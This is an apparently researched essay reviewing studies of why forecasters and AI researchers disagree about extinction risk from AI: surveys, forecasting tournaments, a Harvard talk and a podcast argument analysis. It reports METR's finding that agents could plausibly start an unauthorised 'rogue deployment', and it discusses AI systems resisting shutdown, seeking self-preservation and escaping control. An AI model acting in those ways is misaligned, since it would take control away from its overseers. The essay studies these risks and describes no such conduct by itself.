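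The question about the researchers would also be expected to push the groups apart. In the median pair, a concerned participant called Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would fall from 30% to 15% if it happened. A skeptic called Claire gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't move. If Claire's estimate is closer to right, the event probably won't happen, so Riley will probably go up to 34%. By the study's measure, their disagreement grows by about 10% in expectation. Participants may have reasoned that if people whose thinking they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. Most probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers.

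The groups' other leading questions didn't overlap. Concerned participants wanted to know about a theoretical solution to alignment, a long war between major powers, and the METR finding. Skeptics wanted to know whether there would be technology able to kill everyone, whether an AI would swing an election by itself, and whether developers would have to disable an expensive AI that had sought power. Each list fits its group's doubts. Many skeptics, for example, thought extinction unlikely because killing every human is hard, so a new way to do it would matter to them even if it wasn't evidence of what an AI would want.

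Some common subjects of public debate turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in either group would not change their forecast on learning whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require tests before AI systems were released.

The result for instrumental convergence is more surprising. Both sides considered it important, but the median person in each group saw no value as evidence in four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models. One concerned participant thought such results were easy to produce, and one skeptic already found them likely. A more dramatic demonstration might matter, since the METR question involves the same kinds of behavior. Skeptics generally wanted to see dangerous abilities in the real world before giving much weight to theories about them.

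Participants disagreed about how likely explosive economic growth was and what it would mean for the danger from AI. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, since AI would be very powerful. Eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, in some cases because it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. The other four thought it would make no difference.

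Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events by 2030 explain little of the disagreement, and that any single crux accounts for perhaps 5–10% of it. Part of the reason is that a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Participants also considered each event separately, so nobody knows how they would react to several surprises at once.

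The answers were shaky. Concerned participants considered how likely catastrophe would be if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, which is lower than their forecast without the incidents. They also hadn't expected new policies to affect their views much, but policy changed the views of three of them that spring. With so few participants, not many of the 33 questions ranked reliably above the others. The finding that no question came close to closing the gap is much more reliable than the ranking.

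### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap narrowed far more when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, or a collapse in wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median skeptic put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The two groups differed mainly about when such an outcome might happen.

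| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole. By that count, the groups are even closer. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts even 80 years ahead, and a skeptic's 20% for the eight centuries after 2200 may reflect little more than ignorance.

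The outcomes also include harm that people do with AI, so forecasters can agree on the total and still disagree about how AI would treat people. The median probability of extinction by 2100 through deliberate human misuse of AI was 0.5% among the concerned and 0.03% among the skeptics. For an AI that causes extinction intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned, 4% compared with 2%, to people misusing AI in ways that drastically lowered wellbeing.

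The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, each giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and possibly a decision not to use powerful AI widely. Some thought AI would remain a tool, and others thought humans and AI would gradually merge.

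From the forecasts and discussions, Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of the long-term disagreement:

- How long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in all relevant areas, which is a matter of speed.
- How commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, which is a matter of their aims.
- Whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which is a matter of power.
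- How well society will respond to the danger.

Only one of the sources of disagreement, the one about AI's goals, concerns its attitude toward humans. Skeptics turned the pessimists' counting argument around, saying that an AI could want almost anything and that wiping people out would serve only a small share of its possible goals. The pessimists gave the usual reply that an AI needn't want people dead to kill them. Skeptics also argued that violence has serious drawbacks and that an AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

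One skeptic, Gus, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15%, and thought a few other skeptics would find even that high. Someone who held that view and shared the skeptics' median forecast of 0.1% would have to put the combined chance of everything else that has to go wrong at less than 1%. Most of that person's optimism would come from doubts about speed and power, and from trust in society's response. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises likewise doubted disempowerment far more than alignment difficulty.

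### Beyond AI

The discussions also revealed differences that went beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that disappeared when humans arrived. Like Carlsmith and Soares, the two sides disagreed about which outcome required many things to happen, disaster or survival. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival alongside smarter machines was the extraordinary claim.

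Rosenberg and colleagues drew these contrasts from what participants wrote and said, and didn't test them separately. If the contrasts are real, they would help explain why neither side's arguments had much effect, because people who differ in this way also disagree about what should count as evidence.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the collaboration's questions stay open until 2030, but 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved when the institute scored them in 2025. It summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

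| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

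The tournament's superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. These results suggest that AI is progressing faster than many skeptics expected, though the averages cover only four questions. The results are not direct evidence about whether AI would have dangerous aims.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public but failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so a reader can't choose an extinction estimate by picking the better forecasters. The experts'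 more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks are a reason to take their timelines more seriously, but they only weakly support the rest of the experts' case.

The METR question is still open too. The nearest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR investigated whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures.

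That falls short of the 2023 question, which required models to evade being switched off. It isn't clear how demanding that requirement is. An AI might qualify by renting servers from several companies and starting new copies whenever someone deleted one, or it might have to break into secure data centers and hide there, which would be much harder. METR also let companies redact information or leave the exercise quietly, so the pilot may have missed problems that a stricter inquiry would have revealed.

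Even so, a skeptic who gave the finding a 1% chance in 2023 should probably give it considerably more now. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. If METR eventually finds all the abilities in the question, the 2023 forecasts imply that the median skeptic's forecast will rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's will stay at 25%.

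## Do sceptical experts reject the arguments for risk, or not know them?

The skeptics in the eight-week collaboration could list the best arguments for concern, and a median of 80 hours' work hardly changed their views. Few AI researchers have spent that long on the subject. Some may doubt the danger because they have considered the arguments and found them weak, and others because they have never come across the arguments. Anyone who uses expert opinion as evidence needs to know which, because a person's doubts are little evidence against an argument they have never heard.

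### Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether sceptics reject the arguments for risk or don't know them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

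Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals (37% agreed) also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (35%) and that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%). Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78%, or 77% in the detailed results).

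Field describes these as two clusters of experts, but the evidence is a set of correlations between beliefs, which would also appear if most experts stood somewhere between the two views.

The 78% also supports the worried side less than it seems to. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

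### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with different goals would seek the same means. Field's detailed results show that 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field understates this familiarity in the abstract by writing that only 21% "had heard of" the concept. The alignment problem was much better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

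Even the 63% figure probably overstates how many experts don't know the idea. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing a model that makes small errors on its training data. Nearly everyone who trains models does something like this, so many of that 43% evidently know the idea without the name. The same may be true of instrumental convergence. About half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so roughly three in ten must have expected this without knowing the term well.

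The less familiar people were with the safety concepts, the less worried they tended to be. Of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors). Only 15% of those who knew that term thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Some of the links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

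Field suggests that experts may be skeptical more because they don't know the arguments than because they reject them. But skepticism could easily be the cause of the unfamiliarity. People who are worried about AI look for the literature on its dangers, while a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read it, so the worried would know the arguments better whether the arguments were good or bad. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but explaining the term to other people would convince few of them.

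Occupation also matters. Safety researchers know these terms from their work, and many chose that work because they were already worried. The seven safety researchers' average answer on turning AI off was so low that none of them can have agreed with the statement. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%.

The short passages were a better test, because Field assigned them at random. They included a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. For comparison, some people read a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

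This doesn't show that the arguments fail to persuade, because the test could easily have missed a modest effect. People spent less than five minutes on the reading, and only 87 continued past it, or about 22 for each passage. Still, the survey didn't show that learning the arguments changes minds, and this test was the only part of it that could have.

### An hour with the arguments

Vael Gates gave researchers much longer to respond, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, according to the *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. The interviews covered their reactions to arguments for risk from advanced systems, including that a highly intelligent system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended and that it would have an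 incentive to stop people from shutting it down.

The researchers were split on both arguments. Some who disagreed said that people would oversee the system, or that nobody would give it an objective that created such an incentive. LeCun, who certainly knew the argument, had said much the same to Russell in 2019.

Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, and based the nine survey statements on the most common ones. Researchers therefore said things like "We can always just turn off our AIs" after someone had put the case for danger to them. A person who agrees with that statement may never have heard the standard reply, or may have heard it and found it unconvincing.

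When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That suggests an hour's conversation changes beliefs more than a five-minute passage does, but there was no comparison group and people were judging the effect on themselves. A lasting effect could mean anything from a new fear of extinction to thinking about the subject more often. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates observed that some people are markedly more sympathetic to AI safety arguments than others. If so, the same explanation would persuade only some skeptics.

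### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

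Attendees twice chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
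|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may well be chance, but overall, the more people already knew, the less their views changed over the evening.

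Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity with the arguments and estimated risk before the talk. Afterward there was one, with people who knew more giving lower estimates. The obvious explanation is that they had already taken the arguments into account, but if knowing the arguments had made them more worried, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the newcomers overreacted to one persuasive talk, or perhaps the better-informed had heard counterarguments that didn't come up there.

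This differs from what Field found, probably because of who attended. People who had read the arguments and dismissed them would rarely go to a talk with that title. The study therefore shows how interested people respond to the case for danger, but not whether it would persuade a skeptical engineer. It also had no comparison group or later follow-up, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-authored the study. A talk by LeCun might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction.

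### What thousands of researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its latest published results are from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% thought good outcomes from AI as capable as humans were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

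The median estimate for human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on the other. The 10% version covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. That is a narrower category than catastrophes caused by AI in general, so its median should have been lower. Different researchers answered each version, but the mismatch suggests their estimates were rough.

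The survey also asked researchers to judge arguments they had just read, so ignorance can't fully explain their answers. After reading a short argument for an intelligence explosion, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. After reading Russell's description of the alignment problem, a majority rated the problem at least very important, and harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than those other problems. It seems that many researchers can accept that an argument identifies a real problem without changing their priorities.

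### Who answers these surveys?

Critics say the survey exaggerates researchers' concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

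Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. If people who gave extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to take part as everyone else, correcting for that would reduce their share from 38–51% to about 17–26%, still a substantial minority.

AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that a bias this large is unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The most useful evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about that subject.

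That is good evidence that the 5% figure didn't come from committed worriers. Those who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as the whole group, which is some evidence that lack of thought doesn't explain researchers' low numbers. But this doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions. A researcher who has never considered extinction, and is suddenly asked for its probability, may write 5% because it sounds suitably cautious.

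Researchers at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers told "a very different story" and suggested little concern about existential risk. AI Impacts points out that that survey's response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for its own. The two surveys' results are also compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day.

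Opinion may have changed since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But people can want a slowdown for many reasons, so the result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

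### When experts read each other's reasons

A Delphi study is designed to reduce disagreement that comes from missing information or misunderstood questions. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated the severity of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

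The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. These figures aren't comparable with estimates of the chance of extinction, because harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

The experts put substantial probability on moderate harm as well as on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that the experts were more uncertain about how bad the harm would be than about whether it would occur. An average rating can hide that kind of uncertainty. For example, AIs with dangerous capabilities and reckless competition between developers both got an average severity rating of 3.49, but the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.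 The margins of error for these two probabilities overlap.

Two experts can know all the same arguments and expect the same average level of harm, yet disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, the question that dominates the public debate. Suppose that one is sure harm will reach level 4, while the other thinks level 3 and level 5, which is catastrophe, are equally likely. Both expect an average of 4, but the first gives catastrophe no chance and the second gives it a 50% chance.

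### How much could ignorance explain?

Field's figures allow a rough upper limit on how much of the support for these claims comes from ignorance of the concepts. Suppose that familiarity caused the whole difference between the groups, and that everyone came to answer like the people who already know the concepts. The share who think we can always turn off a misbehaving AI would fall from 35% to 15%, so ignorance would account for more than half of the support for that claim. The share who think future AIs will be tools without their own goals would fall from 37% to 29%, so ignorance would account for only about a fifth of the support for that one.

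The difference makes some sense. Someone who has never considered that a machine might have a reason to resist being turned off can learn the idea in a minute, and may then see that an off switch is not a complete answer. But learning a definition can't settle whether future AIs will have goals of their own, because that depends on what developers build and what training does. The real effects are probably smaller than these upper limits, since people who are already worried are more likely to learn the terms.

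Plain ignorance is also becoming rarer. Field's survey dates from before February 2025. By September 2026, after the warnings from inside Anthropic, the risk of human extinction from AI was major news, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained the fears to Axios's general readers. Nobody learns the theory of instrumental convergence from news stories, but an AI researcher can hardly have missed that some colleagues expect disaster. Repeating Field's survey would show whether skepticism has fallen as familiarity has risen.

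Ignorance of the arguments explains very little of the disagreement among the people who lead the debate. Some of the lowest estimates of the risk come from people who have studied the case for danger closely, such as Thorstad and the sceptics in the eight-week collaboration. Their estimates were well below the 5% given by the typical AI researcher, who has thought about the subject far less.

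## Where do the two sides part ways in recorded debates?

People who know the arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous and still reject them must disagree with some step in them. Comparing the reasons both sides have given in public is one way to find that step. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) does this using the Lex Fridman Podcast, where researchers, executives and other public figures usually talk for two or three hours. The paper's September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

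Two of the three had already argued that the kind of belief a conflict is about matters. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, give the example of a company that might open a daycare center. Its staff could disagree about cause and effect (whether the center would help parents) or about values (whether helping parents is unfair to everyone else). In experiments with invented conflicts, observers expected those over values to be harder to resolve.

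### Turning an interview into premises

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises, which they sort into five types:

- A factual premise states what is or has been the case, such as that engineers refined turbojets over decades.
- A forecast states what will happen without explaining why, such as that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- A causal premise links a cause to an effect, such as that good AIs could stop rogue ones.
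- A definitional premise states what a term covers, such as that claims nobody can test are not science.
- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad, such as that human extinction would be bad.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, extracted the chains separately, and a third model compared their answers and produced the final version. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid, assuming that each speaker was trying to be coherent. For example, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that permanently safe AI would need extremely complex software that stayed free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever managed this.

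The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. They then analyzed the other 9,182 pairs in three steps:

1. Ask whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If so, the pair isn't a disagreement. This left 7,526 pairs.
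2. Find the premises that conflict, and classify each conflict by type. The models found at least one conflict in 7,477 pairs.
3. Ask whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A conflict that would remain is a root divergence, and a pair can have several.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy are one of the pairs that Truong and colleagues present in full. Fridman interviewed LeCun on 7 March 2024 (episode #416) and Yampolskiy on 2 June (episode #431).

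LeCun's chain has 15 premises, including several about bioweapons and persuasion. The main argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence will arrive gradually. Engineers will build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go.
2. Evolution gave social species a desire to dominate, but people have little reason to build one into AI, and they can give it explicit guardrails such as obeying humans.
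3. Better AI will be more controllable and therefore safer, just as better turbojets are safer.
4. If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.
5. The risk of catastrophe is therefore overstated and manageable.

Yampolskiy's chain has eight premises:

1. AI systems keep learning, and will eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
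2. Keeping them safe permanently would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs for a hundred years or more.
3. Mathematical checks of software never give complete certainty, least of all for a program that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere.
4. After an existential catastrophe, there is no second chance.
5. Permanent control of superintelligence is therefore impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

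The models found seven conflicts between these chains, three of which are roots. The first root is a disagreement over a forecast, namely whether AI will develop gradually enough for guardrails to keep up. The four conflicts that aren't roots all depend on it, including whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will obey and whether better AI is safer AI. The second root is a causal disagreement about whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones. The third, which the models classified as factual, is about whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance.

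In both the causal and the factual roots of the disagreement, LeCun disputes Yampolskiy's premise that nobody gets a second chance, so the two look like one disagreement about whether people could recover from a failure. Their conclusions may also be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that planes will never crash, but the risk of flying is manageable. Yampolskiy could answer that a plane crash doesn't threaten humanity's survival, and that even a small yearly risk of extinction adds up.

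Truong and colleagues conclude that Yampolskiy and LeCun don't differ in values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is probably right, because LeCun argues that a catastrophe is unlikely, not that it would be acceptable. But neither chain includes a premise about what is good or bad, so comparing them could hardly have revealed a difference in values. In the 2025 version of the study, the models filled in for Yampolskiy the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad, but nothing similar for LeCun.

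### Designed or grown

According to the 2025 version, LeCun and Yampolskiy's only root disagreement was over whether people can control advanced AI through its design. Truong and colleagues traced the wider debate to the same question. Optimists tend to think engineers decide how a system will behave, while pessimists expect unanticipated behavior to emerge.

LeCun and Yampolskiy had exchanged views on this question. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman read out a post in which LeCun wrote that AI "is not something that just happens", and that people control the risks because they build it. Yampolskiy, who said he enjoys debating LeCun on Facebook, replied that this was true of older programs whose rules people wrote by hand. He said today's developers supply data and computing power, the model grows like an "alien plant", and they start testing what it can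 do only afterwards. He guessed that a model trained for six months takes two or three years to understand even at a basic level.

Fridman objected that people could learn from GPT-4 roughly what GPT-5 would be able to do. He found it hard to believe that a system that helps people write emails could have hidden abilities far greater than those they had seen. Yampolskiy answered that people can only test for things they think of. You might talk to a savant without realizing that he can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, because you wouldn't know to ask.

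Both sides are partly right. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the tests, so a language model is hardly a natural phenomenon, but they don't choose the billions of numbers that training produces. LeCun's position is also more qualified than his slogan. According to his chain, explicit guardrails would work in the "objective-driven" systems he wants to build, but language models can't be controlled this way. He and Yampolskiy could therefore largely agree that today's design methods give little control, and disagree about whether a better design will replace them. The comparison in the 2026 version leaves out this exchange because the models paired LeCun's chain with one that doesn't include Yampolskiy's remarks about growing AI.

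### What divides the other pairs

Across all 7,477 pairs, Truong and colleagues compared the types of root divergence with the mix they would expect if every type of premise were equally likely to cause conflict. In LeCun's and Yampolskiy's chains, for example, 12 of the 23 premises are factual, seven are causal, three are forecasts and one is definitional. If conflicts were spread evenly, about 52% of the roots would be factual and 13% would be forecasts. The pair has three roots, each of a different type. One is factual and one is a forecast, so each type makes up 33% of the roots, which is less than expected for facts and more than expected for forecasts. The table gives the averages for all the pairs.

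| Type of premise | Expected share of roots | Actual share | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Optimists and pessimists cite many facts, but facts are seldom the root of their disagreement. About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what causes what or what will happen. In the eight-week collaboration, the main sources of long-term disagreement were also about what would happen rather than what would be good.

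The intervals are wide because the pairs overlap. One optimistic conclusion can appear in as many as 106 pairs, so an unusual one affects many of them. To allow for this, Truong and colleagues drew new sets of 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions at random from the originals, with repeats, and recalculated the differences. They did this 2,000 times and reported the range of the middle 95% of results. If they had treated every pair as independent, the interval for causal premises would have been 10.6 to 12.4 points, about a sixth as wide as the one they reported. Even the wider intervals don't account for mistakes by the models or for several conclusions coming from the same guest.

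The two sides clash over values almost exactly as often as the baseline predicts. Evaluative premises account for 16.1% of all conflicts but 11.1% of root divergences. The models usually judged that clashes over values depended on some other disagreement, such as whether anyone can control AI.

### The arguments each side gives

Truong and colleagues also had the models group the chains by the mechanism they describe. These are the five that the most speakers on each side used:

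| Optimists | Speakers | Pessimists | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon | 10 | Misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people | 12 |
| The danger is people misusing AI, which has no will of its own | 8 | Technology is growing faster than people's wisdom in using it | 10 |
| AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten people | 5 | AI that improves or copies itself will escape control | 10 |
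| Advanced AI would help people survive other threats | 5 | AI is advancing faster than safety work and public understanding | 9 |
| Other threats, such as nuclear war, deserve more attention | 5 | A few organizations or states could use AI to control everyone else | 7 |

LeCun also used the argument about evolved drives against Russell, saying that because people design AI, it lacks the urge to dominate that natural selection gave humans. Pessimists respond to this in different ways. The most common pessimistic argument in the table relies on instrumental convergence, so it doesn't require AI to have inborn drives. One speaker argued that competition will select for aggressive and self-copying AIs, much as evolution did among animals. Another accepted that an AI need not have an instinct for self-preservation, but concluded that whether it has one depends on what its designers do, and considered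 this a risk. That speaker shares LeCun's premise about evolution but trusts designers less.

The catalog also contains some disagreement about values. Four speakers counted as optimists about existential risk because they thought machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. Most people who fear extinction would not find that reassuring, and Hendrycks would probably call some of these speakers successionists.

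### How AI companionship differs

Truong and colleagues analyzed 255 pairs of arguments about AI and human relationships. Evaluative premises made up 29.6% of the root divergences, compared with 11.1% in the extinction debate, and definitional premises made up 10.4%, compared with 4.0%. Causal premises were still the largest group, at 42.3%.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. In a different episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact. His reasoning is consistent with her figure, and he could accept it and still object because the companionship isn't human. All three conflicts between Kuyda and Huberman are about values.

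But people also talk more about values when they discuss relationships. Evaluative premises make up 25.7% of the premises at baseline, and their share of the points where people part ways is only four points higher, with an interval from −8.8 to +17.2. The interval for definitions also includes zero. Values and definitions seem to matter more in this debate than in the one about extinction, but Truong and colleagues can't show that people part ways over them more often than their share of the premises would predict.

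### How far to trust the chains

Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the chains without reservation. Their comments refer to interview summaries that the models also wrote, so the reviewers might have missed errors in those summaries.

The human check covered the extraction of chains but not the search for conflicts and roots, on which the main results depend. For those steps, Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed. In the extinction debate, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Both matched the final decision about whether a conflict was a root 72.5% of the time. Models can also agree because they share a bias. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models identified the sources of conflicts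 almost as well as people did but attributed them to causal beliefs too often. That bias would inflate the 40.1% for causal premises, but it can't be overwhelming, since the same models found many conflicts over values in the companionship debate.

Unstated premises are a particular problem for the conclusion about values. In the 2025 version, about 96% of the chains contained at least one premise that the models had supplied, and speakers had left more than 90% of moral premises unsaid. When a model fills in a speaker's values, it will probably use ones that nearly everyone shares. If a guest privately thought that human extinction would be no great loss, the model might well attribute the opposite view to them.

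The reasons experts give in public may also differ from their private ones. When Fridman interviewed them, Yampolskiy had a new book about uncontrollable AI, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its models. LeCun said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else", a view that may be sincere but also suited his employer. Koçak and colleagues point out that even sincere people may not know what led them to their opinions.

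All the guests also came from one podcast, whose host chose them and the questions. Many aren't experts on AI. One pair in the extinction debate is the film director Alex Garland and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who appeared 337 episodes apart. Most guests never got to answer the person the models paired them with. The interviews go back to 2018, so some pairs may also have disagreed about the future of AI simply because one guest had seen several more years of its development.

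## How much of the dispute is about speed and power rather than attitude?

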